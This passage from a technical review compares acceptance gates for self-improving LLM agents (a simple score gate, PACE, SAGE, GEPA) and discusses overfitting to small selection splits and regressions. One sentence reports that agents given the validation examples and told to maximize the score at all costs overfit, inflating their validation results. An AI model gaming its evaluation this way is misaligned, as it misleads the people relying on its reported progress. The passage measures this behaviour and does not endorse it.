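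But the models kept almost the same ranking. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set. If later models had merely adapted to the old images, their lead should have shrunk, so Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. They couldn't rule out an equal amount of overfitting in every model, but the old test sets were still useful for identifying the better models.

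AI agents that do machine-learning research show the same pattern. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude Opus agents improve models on eight datasets, with up to several hundred attempts each. Scores on the reused validation set stayed close to scores on a hidden set throughout. The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether a model had beaten the best so far. In most cases, a 32-token prompt let a fresh agent reproduce the result without seeing the validation set, so the successful strategies contained little that was specific to that set.

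Agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the score at all costs. Their validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

These results are reassuring only about reusing large sets. The smallest validation sets in that study had 5,000 items, and the new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images. For a search with at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues' formula limits the error in the final score to 4.7 points with 5,000 items. With 40 items, the limit is 53 points, which is too loose to be useful.

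### Forty tasks to decide and 120 to check

ZayxShawn tested the simple gate on Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The agent solved grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and a separate model proposed one change to its prompt each round. The gate used the same 40 problems throughout. ZayxShawn used another 120 problems, which the gate never used, to check whether each acceptance was false or harmful.

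In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, and removing it was the only large improvement available. In the second, the prompt had no planted fault, and the agent sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, so they varied from run to run. The table shows averages over five runs per model for the first experiment and three for the second.

| Experiment | Model | Simple gate: edits accepted | False | Harmful | Simple gate: change in accuracy | PACE: edits accepted | PACE: change in accuracy |
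|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One real improvement | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| One real improvement | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| No large improvement | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | not given | −4.9 points | 0.3 | 0 |
| No large improvement | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | not given | −3.1 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
| No large improvement | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | not given | 0 | 0 | 0 |

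In the first experiment, false acceptances did little damage to the 1.5B model, which gained as much with the simple gate as with PACE. The 3B model did 20 points worse on average with the simple gate than with PACE, but its results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 30 points) that this difference could be due to chance.

The second experiment is better evidence of a high rate of false acceptance, because it includes about 150 accepted edits, but it is weaker evidence of harm. The 3B model accepted 40 edits over three runs, all of them false, and its accuracy didn't change, so most of those edits were probably useless rather than harmful. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, but the standard deviation was 3.0 points over only three runs, so the loss could be due to chance.

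The audit labels are also imprecise. If an edit truly gains 3 points and changes the result on a fifth of the problems, an audit of 120 problems would label it false about a quarter of the time. That error is too small to explain rates of 72% to 100%, but it makes the rates in the first experiment less certain, since they are based on only about 16 acceptances per model.

The simple gate behaved similarly on two other benchmarks. With sampled answers, it accepted 12 to 16 edits per run on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Between 67% and 93% of these acceptances were false, and accuracy ended 1 to 3 points lower than it started.

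### Why the simple gate kept accepting edits

The number of chance acceptances depends heavily on whether the gate runs the incumbent again each round. Suppose a worthless edit gets 28 of 40 problems right through lucky sampling, instead of its usual 25. If the gate keeps 28 as the score to beat, as SkillOpt would, chance acceptances become rarer as the run goes on. If the gate runs the incumbent again, its score will probably fall back toward 25, and the next worthless edit will have nearly even odds of being accepted. In that case, edits keep replacing one another at a steady rate without improving the agent.

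ZayxShawn doesn't state directly whether the simple gate re-scored the incumbent or used a stored score, but the evidence suggests that it re-scored. The formula compares the candidate with the current incumbent, not with the best score so far. PACE runs both versions on each problem, and the paper says that this adds no model calls beyond those the simple gate already makes. That would be false if the simple gate had stored the incumbent's score.

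The number of acceptances is also consistent with a gate that re-scored the incumbent. The reported evaluation counts imply 26 or 52 rounds per run in the first experiment, depending on whether a pair of answers counts as two evaluations or one. If the second experiment had the same number of rounds, a gate with a stored score would accept three or four worthless edits per run. A gate that re-scored the incumbent would accept roughly 11 to 22, close to the observed 13 to 21.

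Re-scoring matters only if the agent's answers vary between runs. ZayxShawn reports that on ordinary GSM8K, without the planted fault, the simple gate accepted essentially nothing, and attributes this to the models already being near their best. But the second experiment also had no planted fault, and it produced many acceptances. Sampling is the most likely reason for the difference.

The churn therefore comes mainly from noisy answers, a small selection split and the re-scoring of the incumbent. A developer could reduce it without a new statistical test by storing the incumbent's score or averaging several runs per task.

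### The betting test

PACE ignores ties and treats each discordant pair as a bet that the candidate is better.

1. The test starts with a wealth of 1.
2. If the candidate solves a task that the incumbent fails, the wealth is multiplied by 1.5.
3. If the incumbent solves a task that the candidate fails, the wealth is multiplied by 0.5.
4. If the wealth reaches 20, the candidate replaces the incumbent.
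5. If the tasks run out first, the incumbent stays.

Eight straight wins are enough, because $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$, while seven give only 17.1. The candidate needs 10 wins if it has one early loss and 11 if it has two.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is at most as likely as a loss. The expected multiplier is then at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.5 = 1,$$

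so the bet is fair or unfavorable. A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that a gambler in such a game ever reaches 20 times the starting wealth to 1 in 20. This gives PACE its 5% limit on accepting a candidate that isn't better.

The limit holds even though the test can stop after any task. With an ordinary significance test, checking the result after every task and stopping as soon as it looks significant produces more than 5% false positives. The exact paired test in *SAGE*, for example, is valid for a number of tasks chosen in advance.

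ZayxShawn reports that PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple gate with the 1.5B model, 1,712 compared with 2,080. The published algorithm can't account for the whole reduction, because it stops early only when it accepts an edit, and it accepted one per run. The experiment probably also stopped comparisons that the candidate could no longer win, which is a sensible addition and doesn't weaken the 5% limit. A simple gate with a stored score would need even fewer evaluations, since it runs only the candidate.

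### What the 5% limit covers

The limit applies to each candidate separately, and ZayxShawn says it doesn't cover a whole run. If a run tests 50 worthless candidates and each has a 5% chance of passing, 2.5 will pass on average. In practice, the rate is much lower with 40 tasks, because few worthless edits produce enough discordant pairs to reach a wealth of 20. The neutral edit in the earlier example would pass about 0.3% of the time, so a run that tested 50 such edits would have about a one in seven chance of accepting at least one.

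A developer who wants a 5% limit for the whole run could raise the threshold. For 50 candidates, the Bonferroni correction raises it from 20 to 1,000, so a candidate would need 18 straight wins. ZayxShawn tried a different correction, which adjusts the error rate as the run proceeds. At a strict setting, it completely missed the planted 57-point improvement.

Reuse weakens the guarantee further. The 5% limit assumes that the candidate doesn't depend on the selection tasks. That assumption holds until the first acceptance, provided the reflecting model sees neither the tasks nor the scores, because the model can't learn anything about particular tasks from a series of rejections. Once the gate has accepted an edit, the incumbent depends on those tasks, and so do the candidates that build on it. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this dependence as an empirical question.

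The limit also fails if a developer writes several candidates, picks the one that scores best, and then applies the test to the same tasks. With four candidates, the chance of a false acceptance could be as high as 20%.

### How many real improvements the test rejects

The PACE experiments mostly cover two extremes. The planted improvement was so large that a paired test with a fixed number of tasks also found it every time. In the second experiment, a gate that rejected everything would have done as well as PACE. The reported averages imply that PACE accepted two edits over nine runs and that both were false.

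Most useful edits fall between these extremes. The table shows the results of applying PACE to the three edits from the earlier example, each of which changes the result on 20% of tasks.

| Edit | True effect | Simple gate, 40 tasks | PACE, 40 tasks | PACE, 140 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +10 points | 90% | 8% | 71% |
| Neutral | 0 | 43% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Harmful | −10 points | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

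With 40 tasks, PACE would reject the helpful edit more than nine times in ten. The edit changes only about eight results, so it can pass only if nearly all of them are wins. The model may propose a rejected improvement again later, but the agent has to work without it until then.

ZayxShawn ran one experiment with a more moderate improvement of about 18 points. PACE gained 14 points with no false acceptances. The simple gate gained all 18, but 17% of its acceptances were harmful.

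More tasks help PACE accept moderate improvements, but they can't make it reliably accept small ones. It takes almost two wins to make up for one loss, so the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the discordant pairs. An edit that fixes 12% of tasks and breaks 8% wins only 60% of those pairs, although it improves the true score by 4 points. PACE would accept it less than half the time, however many tasks were available. A smaller bet would fix this, but accepting a large improvement would then take more straight wins.

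ZayxShawn acknowledges that PACE is the wrong choice when improvements are likely to be small and missing one is worse than accepting a useless edit. The evidence is also limited to three to five runs per setting, one family of small models, one proposing model, and a revision loop that ZayxShawn built for the purpose. Current agents may make fewer useless edits, and their longer tasks may produce noisier scores.

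### A larger test of stricter gates

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested whether stricter gates improve an agent over a whole run. They fixed their hypotheses and methods in advance and ran each configuration eight times. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions, producing four candidates per round. The tasks were GSM8K and two classification benchmarks, TREC (questions) and Banking77 (bank customers' requests). Hu and Tang measured the real results on a separate set of 600 items.

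The simple gate did less harm than the PACE experiments suggest. Earlier trial runs had shown a decline on Banking77 with 16 selection items. When that setting was tested in eight later runs, accuracy ended only 0.6 points below the start and four of the eight runs ended lower, which is consistent with no change.

Stricter gates didn't help. One chose a candidate on half the selection items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below the simple gate on average, a difference that could be chance. Another adjusted its threshold to how good or bad earlier candidates had been and ended 2.1 points lower. A conventional paired test at the 5% level did worst on TREC, where it missed 7.4 points of improvement with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

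These runs didn't include PACE, but the paired test's result suggests PACE would have a similar problem. With 16 items, a candidate would need at least eight wins and almost no losses to be accepted.

The simple gate probably did well because many candidates were either much better or clearly worse than the incumbent. In the trial runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often brought a large improvement, which a strict gate can miss. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the incumbent, and even a weak gate could reject the many that were clearly worse. Hu and Tang also suggest that the incumbent's lucky score acted as a hidden threshold. In their loops, unlike in the second PACE experiment, much of that luck came from which items were in the selection set, so rerunning the incumbent on the same items wouldn't remove it.

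The simple gate did much worse as a measure of progress. With 16 selection items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than real accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The problem also affected a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, when it started from instructions that were already good. In the four planned runs with 16 items, selection scores rose 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while real accuracy fell 2.2 points on TREC and didn't change on Banking77.

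A larger selection set also led to better instructions in some cases. On TREC, moving from 16 to 256 items raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points with the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 with the larger one. On GSM8K, the larger set made no clear difference. It requires 16 times as many evaluations.

A separate check at the end takes far fewer evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the starting instructions and a late version on 64 items that the gate had never used. This took about a tenth as many evaluations as a run with 16 selection items, and it removed the average bias in the reported gain. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, and measuring a gain of only a few points would take several hundred items.

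## SAGE: counting the solved tasks that an edit breaks

An edit can raise the average score and still break tasks that the agent used to solve. Suppose an agent solves 16 of 40 selection tasks, and a candidate edit fixes nine of the other 24 but breaks seven of the 16. The score rises from 40% to 45%, so the simple gate accepts the edit, although it breaks 44% of the tasks the agent could do before.

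*SAGE*, published in September 2026, found losses of about this size among edits that SkillOpt's gate accepted. SAGE's own gate compares the two versions task by task and can count each regression more heavily than each gain. The paper reports fewer regressions and higher scores with this gate, but it omits the figures that would show whether the gate chooses better edits or simply accepts very few.

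### How many solved tasks an accepted edit breaks

The team's main measure is the *regression rate*, the share of the incumbent's solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks. They ran SkillOpt with four open models (DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6) on five benchmarks. The table gives the range across the four models, with the average final score for comparison.

| Benchmark | Solved tasks broken | Average final score |
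|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 38.7–45.6% | 39.4 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 27.5–39.4% | 36.9 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 13.5–20.2% | 51.7 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5–9.6% | 67.7 |
| SearchQA | 2.4–5.9% | 77.2 |

Some of these regressions may have nothing to do with the edits, because answers vary from run to run and even an unchanged document will lose some solved tasks on a second try. If an agent solves a task half the time, it has a 50% chance of failing that task on the run after a success, which would count as a regression. This noise would be worst on hard benchmarks, and the two benchmarks with the lowest scores do have the highest regression rates. *SAGE* reports no rerun of the unchanged document like the one in Moll and colleagues' gate, so it's unclear how much of the 45.6% came from the edits.

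*The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) also found that averages can hide many broken tasks. It compared agents with and without skill libraries in 18 combinations of library, model and benchmark, and the average score rose in all 18. Across them, the agents newly solved 553 tasks and newly failed 324, so regressions canceled 59% of the gains. With skills, the agents failed 16% of the OfficeQA-Pro tasks they had solved without them, and 10% of such tasks on SpreadsheetBench. These rates are lower than SkillOpt's, but they measure the effect of adding a whole library rather than accepting an edit. They also come from single runs, so they include some noise.

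A reasonable skill can break a task that the agent solves without it. In one example from the records, a question asked for the difference between US public-works spending in 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent found the right figures, 549 and 407, and answered 142. With a skill for navigating documents, it took 949 as the 1934 figure and answered 542. Tank and Nama attribute 59 of the 81 regressions on OfficeQA-Pro to errors of this type, in which a skill's procedure leads the agent to the wrong table, year or definition.

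Some apparent regressions are grading errors. On SpreadsheetBench, 32 of the 243 regressions occurred because the grader's software couldn't evaluate the formula the agent had used. A gate that penalizes regressions would count these against the edit too.

### Three conditions for accepting an edit

Earlier gates used parts of SAGE's approach. *SGM* (2025) describes a gate that replaces the incumbent only after a statistical test with a limited chance of error, and Moll and colleagues set a hard limit on regressions. SAGE combines the two and gives regressions extra weight in the test itself.

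The gate runs both versions on the same selection tasks. Let $w$ be the number of wins (tasks that only the candidate solves), $\ell$ the number of regressions, and $n_S$ the number of tasks the incumbent solves. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if all three conditions hold:

$$w-\lambda\ell>0,\qquad p_\lambda(w,\ell)<\alpha,\qquad \frac{\ell}{n_S}\le\tau.$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\tau$. The weight $\lambda$ is at least 1 and sets how many wins offset one regression. The significance level $\alpha$ limits how often the test passes an edit whose true weighted gain is zero or negative. The cap $\tau$ limits the share of solved tasks that a single edit may break.

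To see how $\lambda$ enters the test, let $d$ be the probability that a new task produces a discordant pair, and $q$ the probability that such a pair is a win. The true weighted gain is then

$$dq-\lambda d(1-q)=d\,\big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda\big],$$

which is positive only if $q$ exceeds $q_\lambda=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, the candidate must win more than half of the discordant pairs, and with $\lambda=2$ more than two-thirds. The test computes how likely a candidate exactly at that threshold would be to win at least $w$ of the $m=w+\ell$ pairs:

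$$p_\lambda(w,\ell)=\Pr\big[\text{Bin}(m,q_\lambda)\ge w\big].$$

Implementations of this formula need to use "at least $w$" rather than "more than $w$". With a strict inequality, a single win with no regressions would give $p=0$ and pass. A candidate with no discordant pairs would also get $p=0$, whereas the paper gives it $p=1$.

An edit that passes the test at any ordinary value of $\alpha$ also has a positive weighted gain, so the first condition matters only if the developer turns the test off. If $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are all 1, the gate is the same as the simple gate.

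### How much evidence the test requires

The table gives $p$ for several records. At the usual 5% level, a candidate needs a value below 0.05.

| Wins to regressions | $p$ with $\lambda=1$ | $p$ with $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 4 to 0 | 0.063 | 0.20 |
| 5 to 0 | 0.031 | 0.13 |
| 8 to 0 | 0.004 | 0.039 |
| 10 to 2 | 0.019 | 0.18 |
| 12 to 1 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

With $\lambda=1$, five straight wins are enough for an edit to pass, compared with eight in the betting test described earlier. The result depends on the number of regressions as well as the net gain. Eight wins and no regressions pass easily, but 18 wins and 10 regressions give $p=0.09$ and fail, although both raise the score by eight tasks.

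Doubling the weight makes the test much stricter. With $\lambda=2$, an edit needs eight wins to pass if it has no regressions, and 12 if it has one. This weight also changes which edits count as improvements. An edit that fixes 15% of tasks and breaks 8% raises the true score by seven points, but its weighted gain is negative. Adding selection tasks would only make the gate more likely to reject it.

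One reason for the extra weight is that people may already rely on the tasks the agent solves, so a new failure can harm them more than a new success helps them. *SAGE* justifies the weight less convincingly by treating accepted edits as irreversible, although a developer who keeps old versions can restore one.

The cap is harder to set on a small selection split. If the incumbent solves 6 of 18 tasks, one regression breaks 17% of the solved tasks, so any cap below that rejects every edit that causes a regression. The cap also applies to each edit separately, so it doesn't limit the total loss over a run. With a 5% cap, five accepted edits could break 25 of every 100 tasks the agent originally solved.

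By Tank and Nama's counts, the simple gate would accept all 18 of their libraries. At the 5% level and without a cap, SAGE would accept six with $\lambda=1$ and three with $\lambda=2$. Those three came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SpreadsheetBench, where each library fixed about 60 tasks and broke 16 to 20. A 5% cap would reject even these, because each broke 6% to 7% of the tasks the agent had solved.

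The test also rejects many edits that help. The next table shows how often the edit from the earlier worked example, which fixes 15% of tasks and breaks 5%, would pass at the 5% level without a cap.

| Gate | 18 tasks | 40 tasks | 140 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gate | 76% | 90% | over 99% |
| SAGE, $\lambda=1$ | 6% | 26% | 82% |
| SAGE, $\lambda=2$ | 0.1% | 4% | 18% |

In return, very few worthless edits pass. With 18 tasks and $\lambda=1$, the neutral edit from the same example would pass 0.7% of the time, compared with 39% for the simple gate.

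### The reported gains

*SAGE* kept SkillOpt's method of proposing edits and changed only the gate. Both methods had the same number of proposed edits and the same token budget. SAGE had a lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in the other. It also had the highest final score in all 20, on average 8.73 points above SkillOpt. The table shows averages over the four models.

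| Benchmark | Solved tasks broken, SkillOpt → SAGE | Final score, SkillOpt → SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| LiveMathematicianBench | 34.8% → 0% | 36.9 → 52.3 |
| OfficeQA | 41.5% → 0% | 39.4 → 52.2 |
| ALFWorld | 5.9% → 2.9% | 67.7 → 74.5 |
| SearchQA | 4.0% → 2.5% | 77.2 → 83.2 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 17.4% → 0% | 51.7 → 54.3 |

A version of SAGE with the paired comparison but no statistical test gained 6.20 points over SkillOpt, and adding the test gained another 2.53. The paired comparison can't change a decision by itself, because with $\lambda=1$ and no cap, the version without the test would make exactly the same decisions as the simple gate. If the 6.20 points are a real effect, they must come from the extra weight on regressions, the cap, or both. The paper doesn't report the values of $\lambda$ and $\tau$, so we can't tell which mattered.

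Moll and colleagues provide some independent support for limiting regressions. When they removed their limit and required only a net gain, the average test score on MedAgentBench fell from 88.8 to 81.8. The evidence for adding a significance test is weaker. In Hu and Tang's planned runs, an ordinary paired test at the 5% level missed large improvements.

*SAGE* argues that its gate helps most where the edits accepted by SkillOpt's gate break the most solved tasks. The results on LiveMathematicianBench and OfficeQA fit this explanation, but others don't. On SpreadsheetBench, the regression rate fell by 17 points, but the score rose by less than three. With GLM-5.2 on SearchQA, the regression rate was 2.4% under both gates, yet the final score was 8.4 points higher with SAGE, a gain that preventing regressions can't easily explain.

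### A gate that accepts almost nothing

A gate that rejects every edit has a regression rate of zero. The paper doesn't include the number of edits that either gate accepted, so the zeros in its results could mean that SAGE chose harmless edits or that it accepted none.

SAGE's rate was zero in 13 of the 20 settings, including every model on LiveMathematicianBench, OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench. In Yang and colleagues' original experiments, these benchmarks had the three smallest selection splits of the five, with about 18, 25 and 40 tasks. If the SAGE experiments used splits of similar size, a 5% test would have rejected most edits on these benchmarks. The other seven settings were all on SearchQA and ALFWorld, which had 200 and 140 selection tasks. The gate must have accepted at least one edit in each of these, because only an accepted edit can count as breaking a task.

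With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt accepted only one update on each of LiveMathematicianBench and OfficeQA. If a stricter gate rejected that update, the run would end with the starting document and therefore no regressions.

The final scores don't settle the question because the paper doesn't give the score of the unedited document. If SAGE accepted nothing, its final score is the starting score, and its lead over SkillOpt means that SkillOpt's edits made the agent worse. That would be an important finding about SkillOpt, but a developer could get the same score as SAGE by leaving the document unedited.

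Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with no skill document, so their results are a partial substitute. The comparison is rough because the SAGE experiments may have used a different version of Qwen3.6, a different starting document and different splits.

| Benchmark | No document (Yang) | SkillOpt (Yang) | SkillOpt (*SAGE*) | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMathematicianBench | 31.2 | 41.6 | 40.3 | 57.1 |
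| SpreadsheetBench | 38.2 | 47.5 | 47.6 | 50.2 |
| SearchQA | 72.7 | 80.3 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| OfficeQA | 45.9 | 47.1 | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| ALFWorld | 59.7 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 72.9 |

On OfficeQA, SAGE scores only 1.5 points higher than using no document, about what a gate that accepted nothing would produce. On LiveMathematicianBench, it scores 26 points higher than using no document, which probably means the gate accepted useful edits or the starting document was already very good. SkillOpt scored about 10 points lower on SearchQA, OfficeQA and ALFWorld in the SAGE experiments than in the original ones, so part of SAGE's lead over it may come from a weak baseline.

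### What would settle the question

The most useful additions would be the number of edits each gate accepted in each run and the test score of the unedited document. If SAGE accepted several edits on LiveMathematicianBench and the unedited document scored well below 50, the gate selected good edits. A rerun of the unchanged document would show how many regressions are noise. Another useful comparison would be a simple gate that requires a minimum gain in score, set so that it accepts as many edits as SAGE. If the two did equally well, the benefit would come from accepting fewer edits rather than from counting regressions.

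The paper also omits the sizes of its test sets, the number of runs and the variation between runs. With DeepSeek, the SkillOpt and SAGE scores on every benchmark except ALFWorld match a whole number of tasks solved out of 82, which suggests test sets of that size. If so, the gain on LiveMathematicianBench was 12 tasks, while the gains of three tasks on SpreadsheetBench and two on SearchQA could easily be chance. Most of the other scores don't match a whole number of tasks out of 82, so they may be averages of several runs or come from different test sets.

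The results also vary less than results from small test sets normally would. If two documents give different results on 10% of 82 tasks, chance alone moves the difference between their scores by about 3.5 points. Yet adding the statistical test raised the score in all 20 settings, and the increase varied by only about 1.3 points around its average of 2.5. Much larger test sets or averaging over many runs could explain this, but the paper mentions neither.

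Tuning may have given SAGE a further advantage. The team chose $\lambda$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ on held-out data, but they don't specify which data or whether the values differ between benchmarks. The simple gate is one of the possible settings, so the tuned gate could never look worse than SkillOpt on the tuning data. They say they didn't use the test set for tuning. They also acknowledge that the error limit, like PACE's, applies to each comparison and not to a whole run.

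The paper links to no code, and no later version with the missing figures appears to be available. Moll and colleagues published most of the equivalent figures for their own gate, along with the code. Their gate accepted 16% of candidates, and 64% of batches led to an edit. The median accepted edit cleared the threshold by three tasks. Three wins without a regression give $p=0.125$, so SAGE's test would reject such an edit at the 5% level. Moll and colleagues' system still gained 48 points over having no skills, through many edits that would each fail a strict test.

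## GEPA and SkillNEO: keeping revisions that do not score best

SkillOpt has a strict gate, so it neither uses nor builds on a candidate that fails to beat the stored score. The prompt optimizer GEPA and a newer method, SkillNEO, separate these two decisions. They choose the version to use by its measured score, but they also keep revising some versions that score lower.

### Repairs that need several edits

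The best reason to keep a lower-scoring version is that some repairs have several parts, and no part helps alone. Suppose an agent misreads a spreadsheet and also saves its results in the wrong format. An edit that fixes only the reading leaves the task unsolved, and the score may even fall if the new steps use up the agent's time. If $f(c)$ is the true success rate with instructions $c$, and $a$ and $b$ are the two edits, then

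$$f(c+a)\le f(c),\qquad f(c+b)\le f(c),\qquad f(c+a+b)>f(c).$$

A gate that requires an improvement at every step can accept this repair only if one candidate contains both edits. A SkillOpt candidate may combine up to four edits, so this is possible, but it may take many attempts. If each revision has a 10% chance of including each edit, both will appear together about once in 100 revisions. A program that kept whichever edit appeared first and built on it would need about 15 revisions on average.

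A half-finished repair scores no better than a useless edit, so a program that keeps every rejected candidate will spend most of its effort on useless ones. Any method that keeps lower-scoring versions needs evidence besides the score to identify which ones are worth more work.

Systems that evolve an agent's program code often keep an archive of past versions. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that picks agents from its archive to modify, favoring those that score well and have few descendants so far. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes these earlier variants as stepping stones. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore still be a good starting point.

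The Darwin Gödel Machine did much worse without its archive, but in He's account that run also had no gate, so it doesn't isolate the archive's effect. A better test would compare the full system with one that always edits the best agent so far. GEPA reports a comparison of this kind for prompts.

### How GEPA chooses a prompt to revise

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a pool that contains only the original prompt and scores that prompt on every item of the selection split. It then repeats five steps until it has used up its budget of runs.

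1. It picks a parent prompt from the pool.
2. The agent attempts three training tasks with the parent. An evaluator returns scores and written feedback, such as compiler errors or a list of missing documents.
3. A model reads the runs and the feedback, and rewrites the prompt. If the system has several prompts, it rewrites one at a time.
4. The agent attempts the same three tasks with the new prompt. The program discards the prompt unless the average score has improved.
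5. A prompt that passes joins the pool, and the program scores it on the whole selection split.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average selection score.

A new prompt stays in the pool whatever it scores on the selection split. Those scores affect only how often GEPA revises it. To choose which prompt to revise, GEPA first finds the prompts with the best score on each selection item. It then sets aside any prompt that another one outscores on at least one item and matches or beats on all the others. It picks randomly from the rest, with each prompt's chances proportional to the number of items on which it is best.

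For example, suppose three prompts have these results on four items:

| Prompt | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | solved | solved | failed | 75% |
| B | solved | failed | failed | solved | 50% |
| C | solved | solved | failed | failed | 50% |

A strict gate would keep only A. GEPA also keeps revising B, the only prompt that solves item 4, but drops C because A solves every item that C solves. A is best or tied for best on three items and B on two, so GEPA picks A 60% of the time and B 40%.

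This rule finds prompts that contain something the highest-scoring prompt lacks, but one lucky answer on an item that every other prompt failed is enough to keep a bad prompt among the possible parents. The mistake wastes some runs, but it doesn't put the bad prompt into use.

GEPA still rejects many partial repairs, because its three-task check requires an immediate gain. At the rates from the earlier worked example, the helpful edit would pass a check on three fresh tasks only 35% of the time, and the harmful edit would pass 10% of the time. Real pass rates are probably higher, because the model has just read the tasks used in the check. The check mainly serves to avoid full evaluations of edits that fail it. The Darwin Gödel Machine similarly tests new agents on 10 tasks, then tests the promising ones on another 50 or 60.

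Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which prompt to revise, using Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks. The original prompts had an average test score of 48.8. Always revising the best prompt so far raised the average to 54.9, revising the top four raised it to 54.0, and GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3. GEPA's rule also scored highest on each benchmark. In the search they illustrate, the program that always revised the best prompt found one improvement, then used the rest of its budget without finding another.

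This is good evidence for keeping alternatives, though the comparison doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. But *SkillNEO* (Ma, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent paper on "naive prompt optimization" found a search with a single line of descent to be competitive in the settings it tested.

GEPA can also combine prompts from two branches if each branch has improved a different part of the system. Combining prompts raised the average score over six benchmarks from 65.2 to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 with Qwen3 8B.

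### How well GEPA's prompts carry over to new tasks

GEPA's selection splits were larger than most in earlier sections. The table gives the split sizes and the test scores for GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Benchmark | Training | Selection | Test | Original prompt | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 150 | 300 | 300 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench (precise output instructions) | 150 | 300 | 294 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
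| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 150 | 300 | 300 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 111 | 111 | 221 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 45 | 45 | 30, five runs each | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | about 123 | about 123 | about 123 | 58.2 | 64.1 |

Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, so at least some of their instructions were not specific to Qwen3 8B.

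Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap between the final test score and the best selection score. With GEPA, the gap was smaller for written instructions than for worked examples in a prompt, which they attribute partly to better models. Earlier research had found that worked examples carry over to new tasks better than instructions do.

But this gap also reflects differences between the tasks in the two splits. IFBench's test split uses 58 types of constraint that appear in neither of the other splits, and AIME's comes from a later year. On PUPA, even the original prompt scored 82.3 on the selection split and 78.6 on the test split. Comparing the improvement over the original prompt on each split is a better measure of overfitting, because it accounts for any difference in difficulty.

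Hu and Tang made that comparison with Qwen3.5-4B, running GEPA five times per setting and checking the results on 600 fresh items. With 16 selection items, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on the question-classification benchmark TREC, but the gain on the fresh items was 19.2. On Banking77, the two gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. With 256 selection items, the two figures differed by at most 3 points.

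The larger selection split gave more accurate scores but no clear improvement in the prompts. With a budget of 2,250 scored runs, the real gain on TREC was 18.5 points with a 16-item split and 19.0 with a 256-item split. Each full evaluation took fewer runs with the smaller split, so GEPA could build a pool of 91 prompts instead of 9, and the extra search seems to have made up for the less accurate scores.

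That may work only while large improvements are easy to find. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompt with 16 selection items, the reported gains were 25 points on both benchmarks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that GEPA, like SkillOpt, brought little general improvement when it started from a good document.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found a similar gap with a current agent built on GPT-5.4. The agent searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations, which model judges score from 0 to 1. GEPA used 24 tasks for training and 24 for selection, and the test split had 500. No topic appeared in more than one split. In the main run, the score rose by 0.202 on the selection split but by only 0.079 on the test split. Two further runs gained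 0.130 and 0.112 on the test split, so the improvement was real, though in the main run it was much smaller than the selection score suggested.

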